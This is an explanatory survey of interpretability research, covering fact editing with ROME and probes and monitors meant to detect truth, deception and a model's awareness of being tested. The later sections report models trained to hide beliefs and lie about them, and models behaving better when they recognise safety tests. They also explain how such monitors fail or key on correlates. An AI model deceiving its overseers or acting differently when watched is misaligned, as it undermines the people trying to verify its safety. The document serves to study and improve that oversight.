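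Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When a sentence about Mary and John's trip to a shop breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", relying partly on which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction that would carry this information in one feedforward layer, which processes each position in the text separately. Patching along that direction from sentences with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later layers. Replacing the layer's whole state increased the preference by 8%.

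Patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave a very different result. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the relevant later components made little difference, and replacing the whole state had a similar effect to patching along the direction. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction carries the order of the names, whereas the direction in the feedforward layer creates an illusion.

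Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test for illusions to the third activation in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Patching along it from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. The third activation partly overlaps with the direction (0, −1, 2), which has no effect on the output because its two contributions cancel. After this overlap is removed, the same patch gives only 1.8, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion too.

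Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In one of their studies of another model, comparable interventions had the predicted effect about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

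The toy example shows that a large drop after removing the disconnected part can't prove an illusion. But Wu and colleagues' calculation doesn't explain why replacing the layer's whole state failed to have the effect of patching one direction within it. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing. A researcher who searches for a direction that turns answers about Marie into answers about Pierre should therefore check that the direction also distinguishes Marie from Pierre when nobody is intervening, and that later layers use the part of it that distinguishes them.

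### Rewriting a fact with ROME

The changes described so far last only while the model processes one input. Editing alters the weights, so the new behaviour persists. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first tried to find where a model recalls a fact, using a kind of patching called causal tracing. It ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", adding noise to the tokens of the name so that the model could no longer identify the building. It then kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered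 8.7 points. Feedforward layers accounted for most of the effect at that position.

ROME therefore treats a feedforward layer as a memory. The layer's final weight matrix, *W*, multiplies a list of activations, the key, and produces an output, the value. Suppose a developer wants the model to say that Marie Curie was born in Kraków. ROME obtains a key *k*\* by averaging the layer's activations at the end of her name over a set of short texts. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Kraków" but barely changes how it continues "Marie Curie is a". The new matrix is

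*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

The matrix *C* summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, so the layer now returns the new value for Marie Curie's key. ROME picks the change that achieves this with the least disturbance to the layer's other outputs.

The equation also tells us what happens to everyone else. For another key *k*, the edit adds the same vector, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, multiplied by

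(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*.

The edit's effect is scaled by a factor that is 1 for Marie Curie's key. If the factor is 0.6 for Pierre's key, the layer's output for Pierre moves by 60% of the amount intended for Marie, and the model may now give Kraków as his birthplace too. The edit affects any input that produces a similar key, whether or not it refers to Marie.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that correlations of this kind inside the model are the main source of unwanted side effects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes these side effects from those on other facts about the same person, which are easier to anticipate. It estimates the risk that editing one fact will alter another by measuring how similar the model's representations of the two facts are, so a developer could check Pierre's birthplace before making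 the edit. Tests that cover only facts about Marie would miss any damage to that fact.

### Editing works where the fact isn't stored

If ROME works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured both the tracing effect and the success of an edit at each of several layers.

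Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, although tracing placed many facts outside the layers that developers normally edit.

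Hase and colleagues also tested an editing task closer to causal tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer when the name was noisy. Tracing results then had some connection with the edit's success, but choosing a fixed layer still worked better. Developers have little practical reason to trace facts before editing them, and some skip this step. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at a software library's default layer.

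Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that it relies on the same combination of disconnected and dormant parts as their misleading patches. When they removed the disconnected part, the equivalent intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore make the model answer "Kraków" by changing a layer that never helped to produce "Warsaw", so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights previously held the fact.

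In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question whether these layers store facts at all. Earlier researchers had reported "knowledge neurons", groups of two to five neurons that, when suppressed, make a fact less likely to appear in the output. Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in the language model BERT and found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those".

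Suppressing the neuron for "these" and "those" had effects that followed both grammatical category and which words tend to appear together. It made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely too, so the label "plural" seems reasonable. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't a plural word (we can say "scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural nouns. The effects were small, with suppression changing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

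Niu and colleagues then used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it named Rome as the capital of Canada. When a prompt began with "Rome is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Italy". They also changed the model's completion of "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer", but it still recommended a dentist when "tooth pain" replaced "toothache". They conclude that feedforward layers store patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge.

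The conclusion goes further than these results. ROME takes its key from the name "Canada", so a prompt that starts with "Rome" never produces that key. The failure shows that the edit changed one route to an answer, but the unedited model may have represented the fact in a way that served several routes. The grammar experiment is more damaging, because it finds a unit that tracks co-occurrence, although its label implies that it tracks a category, and it does so without editing the weights. Niu and colleagues still expect better control once researchers study whole circuits, including attention, and not just feedforward layers.

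### Consequences that fail to follow

A person who comes to believe that Marie Curie was born in Kraków will also change their answer about where Irène Joliot-Curie's mother was born. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models do the same. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model's answers should then include Prince among Carminowe's siblings, and Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The edit should also hold when Prince is called Prince Roger Nelson. The model's answers should still include Tyka as Prince's sister, and its answer about who his mother is should not change.

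The researchers counted only edits that succeeded on the original question, and only related facts the model already knew. Even so, the three editing methods they tested averaged 38% to 66% across the models. They did best with aliases, scoring at least 86.8%. This is some evidence that the edits apply to the person and not only to one string of text. However, the alias "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the original name, "Prince", so it is easier than "Maria Skłodowska" would be for Marie Curie.

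The edited models did much worse on logical consequences. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL got only 26.5% of them right. It also correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about other facts that should have stayed the same, such as who Prince's mother was. In a sample of ROME's failures on three models, the models repeated the old answer in only about a quarter of cases. More often they declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer, so the edits had changed the models' responses about related facts without making them consistent with the edited fact.

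Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights, and beat ROME by 29 points on Meta's LLaMA. The model could therefore work out many consequences of a fact it had just read that it missed when the same fact was edited into its weights. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and ROME did better on the larger ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

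### Removing a person

A developer may want a model to stop answering questions about a private individual or a dangerous subject. Suppressing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B came close to this, since the model could still continue a prompt fluently but lost most of its ability to recall facts about Obama. But in the same study, activating the neuron at a placeholder let the model recall his wife's name without seeing his name. The facts must therefore lie partly in later layers, so suppressing the neuron blocks one way to reach them but does not erase them.

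Whether a removal works also depends on the label. Suppose a developer suppresses the invented unit to remove Marie Curie, and then asks four kinds of question:

- a question that names her, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?"
- a question that describes her, such as "Where was the scientist who took X-ray vans to the front in 1914 born?"
- a question about Pierre, such as "Where was Pierre Curie born?"
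- a question about radioactivity, such as "What did Becquerel discover about uranium salts?"

Each label predicts a different pattern of answers.

| What the unit represents | Questions that name her | Questions that describe her | Questions about Pierre | Questions about radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | change | change | stay the same, except about his wife | stay the same, except about her part in it |
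| Pierre Curie | stay the same, except about her husband | stay the same, except about her husband | change | stay the same, except about his part in it |
| Radioactivity | change for her research, not for her birthplace | change only if the description mentions radioactivity | change for his research, not for his birthplace | change |
| The string "Curie" | change | stay the same | change | stay the same, except when they mention the curie, a unit of measurement |
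| First person to win two Nobel Prizes | stay the same, except about that record | change only if the description mentions the two prizes | stay the same | stay the same |
| Women scientists | change | change | stay the same | stay the same, except about women in the field |

The predictions for "Marie Curie" and "women scientists" are nearly identical, so a developer who asked only these questions could think that the removal had gone perfectly. She is likely to notice if the model still talks about Marie Curie, because she set out to prevent that, but she won't notice that it has lost its knowledge of Rosalind Franklin unless she asks about her.

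Real results would be less clear. Other units may contribute to the same answers, so suppressing this one might hardly change them even if its label is right. Suppressing a unit can also disturb answers for reasons unrelated to what it represents, particularly if the developer reverses its activity, as in the Obama experiment. Harding recommends a comparison with random changes, which would help to separate general damage from the effect of removing the representation of Marie Curie.

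### When a wrong label is good enough

An edit can succeed even if the label it was based on is wrong. For example, ROME can change a birthplace by editing a layer where the fact wasn't stored. Being wrong about the location doesn't matter to a developer who needs only that one answer to change and has checked the neighbouring facts.

A wrong label for a unit can be just as harmless if the correlate and the person always occur together in use. Suppose a private individual has a very rare surname, and everybody who asks the model about him uses it. Suppressing a unit for the surname then stops the model from answering, as suppressing a unit for the man would. The method fails when someone asks about him without using the surname, for example as "the dentist on Mill Street who won the lottery", or when his daughter, who shares the surname, becomes famous. If the developer relied on the wrong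 label when she told him that the model no longer contains information about him, she also gave him a false assurance.

How precise a label has to be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require separating a group of related concepts from the rest, whereas editing a fact requires separating the individual concepts from one another. A unit that mixes Marie, Pierre and radioactivity could be enough to steer a conversation towards the Curies' work, but using it to change Marie's birthplace could change Pierre's as well.

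The harm is greatest when the correlate matters in its own right, as the word "coffin" does to people who write about funerals. The small-town mayor whom the training text mentions only in articles about a bridge collapse is a worse case. If he asks the developer to remove him, and she suppresses the one unit that responds to both him and the collapse, the model may stop answering questions about the collapse. She could detect this problem only by asking the model new questions that mention one without the other.

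## Monitors that read a unit as truth or deception

Some of the labels that matter most for overseeing a model name a property, such as truth, rather than a person. Developers want to know whether a model accepts what it writes, whether it is deceiving somebody, and whether it has noticed that it is being tested. A monitor is a program that reads a unit for such a property while the model runs and raises an alarm when the unit's activity passes a threshold. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic increasingly needs such monitors because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

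Other labels could also fit a unit labelled "true", as with the Marie Curie unit. Suppose it is active on "Paris is the capital of France". It could represent that the statement is true, that the model accepts it, that most people say it, or that it sounds plausible. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs statements that fit some of them but not others. "Pierre Curie was born in Warsaw" is false, but a model trained on inaccurate websites might accept it. Many people say that bats are blind, which is also false. Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun, which is true but sounds implausible.

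### Early truth probes

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but none of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" and "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that responded to the association between "Paris" and "capital of France" would fail in this way, because the association is equally strong in the true sentence and its false negation.

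Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They required only that its answers be consistent, so that a statement and its negation couldn't both be rated probably true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations. They argued that too many other properties are consistent in the same way, such as what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some imagined world.

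Later researchers, including Marks and Tegmark (2023) and Bürger and colleagues (2024), trained probes on both positive and negated statements. This removed one rival explanation of what the probes detect, but Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. A model may therefore represent truth in several ways without having a single unit for it.

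### Standards for calling a state a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets out four requirements for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about matters on which we expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it should give compatible answers to logically related statements and the same answer to paraphrases.
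- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
- Use: the model should rely on it to decide what to write.

For example, if a researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

Accuracy alone can't establish a belief, because researchers can measure it only on settled questions, where "true", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists" usually coincide. They can't test accuracy on a disputed claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", yet such claims are among those where we would most like to know what a model accepts. Uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth the same way across subjects, would let researchers apply a probe trained on settled questions to disputed ones. Herrmann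 and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that we have no way to read.

But a probe can also work across subjects by detecting something other than deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's honest and dishonest answers to 12 geography questions. The probe then separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the form of the dishonest answers, which was similar in all three subjects. A stricter test would change the form of the lie as well as its subject. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does something similar by scoring lie probes on up to three kinds of lie that were absent from their training data.

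### Deception probes

By a common definition, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. To train a lie probe, researchers therefore need examples of a model stating things it believes to be false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave a model true statements, preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. The statements were the same in both conditions, so the probe couldn't rely on their wording, but it could succeed by detecting the instruction.

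Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

Cooney and colleagues also developed their own probe. They asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, and the probe read the activations at the "yes" or "no". They trained it on models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Both honest and lying models could answer "no", so the probe couldn't rely on that word alone.

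Cooney and colleagues compared these two probes with two other detectors on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia. All four detectors generally did better on more capable models. They then studied models trained to lie, where it was harder to establish whether a model was lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex, and neither counts as lying. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

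So they trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers denied. One model, trained to believe that the user is a woman, denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Yet when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "allée". Tests like this one are evidence that the belief affects more than the answers in the training examples. But Cooney and colleagues point out that the tests involve a circularity, because to confirm that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie in at least one setting.

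The probes did much worse on these models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, and the follow-up probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

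Part of the fall came from the threshold. AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so guessing again scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still carried some information about lying even though its alarms were nearly useless.

The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to produce the hidden belief about gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still did little better than chance. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its earlier failure. Nobody would have expected this difference from a label such as "deception".

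### Truth, compliance and playing a part

Suppose a developer tells a model to play a flat-earther, and it says that the Earth is flat. The statement contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant but agrees with what the character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a lie because the user reads the same false claim whatever the reason behind it, though someone else could reasonably call it acting. Egan would treat these as two glosses on the same state, but a monitor's designer has to choose between them because they call for different alarms.

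von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers to yes-or-no questions from three models, which answered both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could then separate true answers from false ones by detecting the character's prompt. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt.

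They also built three tests in which the false answer had a property that usually correlates with truth. In the first, the false answer was the more likely continuation. In the second, it matched what a character privately believed. In the third, it followed an instruction that the true answer broke. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe consistently ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones.

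| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Likelihood reversed | Character's belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, positive and negated | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
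| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer falsely (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two probes did well when the false answer was more likely, so they weren't just tracking plausibility. But they failed badly when tested on compliance. Models learn in training to be honest, so a true answer is usually also compliant. Ordinary training examples therefore don't separate the two, just as they don't separate the small-town mayor from the bridge collapse.

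The researchers trained their own probe, in the last row, on extra examples in which an instruction required the false answer. They chose its training examples to remove these correlates, so its perfect scores on the three reversed tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 with the character's prompt is better evidence, because it never trained on those characters. It also scored above 0.9 with the two other models.

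Other correlates probably remain. On one of those models, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three reversed tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other correlate must have caused this failure, but nobody has identified it. The tests also used only single questions. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which a model's representation of truth changed substantially over a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left stability over time out of their four requirements, but a monitor used throughout a long conversation depends on it.

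### Units read as "this is a test"

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than elsewhere, so developers also look for units that represent being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracted the average activations for ordinary use from the average for tests and treated the difference as a direction. Repeating this for six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers gave 480 candidate probes, from which the researchers chose the best for each dataset. They compared these with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied similar probes to a range of models.

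These comparisons rule out some simple explanations, but tests also tend to have a recognisable format, such as multiple choice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote requests from ordinary use in the format of a benchmark, a standard test for models. An ordinary probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formal language. If a larger model separates formats more sharply, such a probe will score higher on it even if the model is no better at recognising tests.

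The same study trained another probe on examples in which format and purpose varied independently. Its error on the rewritten requests was only 7.2%, and it flagged every test written in a casual style. But neither probe flagged requests from two well-known benchmarks for whether models refuse harmful requests. Either the model didn't represent these requests as tests, or it did so in a way the probes couldn't detect.

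*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair sets the same task, once as a user's request for help and once with wording that refers to a test. The two prompts are matched for style, length and topic, which rules out many other things the direction could represent. But only one of them refers to a test, so the direction could represent that reference rather than the model's judgement that it is being tested.

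"The model thinks it is being tested" can mean that the model recognises a question as an exam question, or that it suspects somebody wants to see how it behaves. A student asking for help with old exam papers gives it reason to think the first but not the second. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains separate probes for the two thoughts, using sentences in which a model first mentions either one in its reasoning. The second matters more for a safety test because it gives the model a reason to behave differently.

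*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a result whose interpretation depends on this distinction. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations. To conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, we need evidence that the direction represents test awareness and not a correlate such as caution or ethical reasoning. Subtracting a direction for either of those would probably also make behaviour worse, and the 8% would then be little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. We also need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting other directions.

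Anthropic has since used a method that describes an activation in words instead of giving it a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn an activation into text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so. A description can distinguish more possibilities than a single number, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. Text about something that only correlates with what the activation represents may help to reconstruct it just as well. The findings therefore need to be checked with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

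### When a correlate becomes rarer

Suppose a developer builds a deception monitor from conversations in which a prompt tells the model to deceive the user, and the monitor's unit responds to that instruction. In her test set, 90 of 100 deceptive transcripts contain the instruction, so the monitor detects 90. After release, the model mostly deceives for other reasons, and only 20 of 100 deceptive transcripts contain the instruction. Detection falls to 20%, although the monitor, its threshold and the model are unchanged.

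A larger test set from the same source would only have given her a more precise estimate of the 90%. She would have learned more from the ten deceptive transcripts without the instruction, because the monitor missed all of them. A second monitor that also caught half of the transcripts without the instruction would have scored 95% in the test, only slightly better than the first. But in use it would catch the 20 with the instruction and 40 of the other 80, or 60%.

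False alarms matter too. Suppose 100 of the model's 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and 1% of the honest ones contain the instruction, perhaps because a novelist wants help with a dishonest character.

| | If use resembled the test | In actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations flagged | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Honest conversations flagged | 999 of 99,900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.3% | 2.0% |
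| Chance that an unflagged conversation is deceptive | 0.01% | 0.08% |

Without information from a monitor, the chance that a conversation is deceptive is 0.1%. If the monitor raises no alarm, that chance falls to 0.01% in the test conditions but hardly changes in actual use.

### SAEs for finding what a monitor tracks

The developer could have avoided this problem if she had known which correlate to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are better suited to finding such unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

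Peng, Movva and colleagues review two studies in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest that SAEs are worse at detecting concepts because they lose some of the information in the original activations.

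In all these tasks, the researcher names the concept at the start. SAEs have done better when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as what predicts whether people click on a headline. A probe needs a concept to start from, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidates. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using SAEs this way to find spurious correlations in existing classifiers. They add that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts, where some newer results are more positive.

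Our developer could run an SAE on flagged and unflagged transcripts and look for features that are more active on the flagged ones. If one is labeled "instructions to play a dishonest character", she can collect honest transcripts with such instructions and deceptive ones without them, and test the monitor on both. The label doesn't have to be exact, because she uses it only to decide what to test next. But if she finds no feature that suggests another explanation, that is weak evidence that the monitor tracks deception, since SAEs can split a concept among several features or learn a feature that misses some examples of it.

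### How much a label has to get right

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one auditing tool among many, useful even if it tracks general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They think the weak hope is plausible but that current methods are far from achieving the strong one.

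Sorting conversations for human review requires the weakest claim about the unit. The monitor only has to find deceptive conversations more often than random selection would, so the unit has to correlate with deception but doesn't have to represent it. Even in actual use, the developer's monitor finds 20 deceptive conversations among 1,019 alarms, whereas a random sample of 1,019 would contain about one. She does need to review some unflagged conversations regularly, or she won't notice when the correlation weakens.

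Blocking an action without review requires more evidence. The same monitor would interrupt 999 honest conversations, including the novelist's, to stop 20 deceptive ones. The developer needs evidence that the unit distinguishes deception from its correlates in legitimate use, including fiction and role play, and that her threshold still works on current conversations. Tests like those of von Klinski and colleagues provide part of this evidence. Evidence that the model uses the unit when it deceives would also help, because such a unit is more likely to remain active when the topic or format changes. But she could justify blocking without settling whether the unit's content is "deception" or "saying what the assistant doesn't accept", provided that both lead to the same decisions in the cases the monitor will encounter. How many false alarms she can accept depends on the action, since pausing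 a payment for a minute is less disruptive than cancelling it.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be used to sort cases, or to block alongside other safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

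A developer who relies on a monitor to certify a model as safe has to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone, even in situations nobody has tested. A correlation measured on past transcripts can't support this, because the unit may have been responding to something that accompanied deception in those transcripts but is missing from the new situations. She needs a reason to expect the unit to respond to deception there too, such as evidence that the model can't deceive without using the unit. Theories of content matter most in practice here, because they connect a unit's label with its use and history as well as with the inputs that have activated it so far.

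A unit that represents deception can still miss some cases of it, so labeling the unit correctly isn't enough for certification, which has to rule out such errors or at least limit them. The developer needs to establish separately what the unit represents and how often it is wrong.

Such findings would be relevant to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It argues, among other claims, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's assessment of its models. It lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. A monitor for test awareness could reduce that doubt if the lack of a signal meant that the model hadn't recognised the test. But if the monitor mainly tracks the format of benchmarks, it will also give no signal during a realistic test that the model has recognised, and the assessment will look more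 trustworthy than it is.
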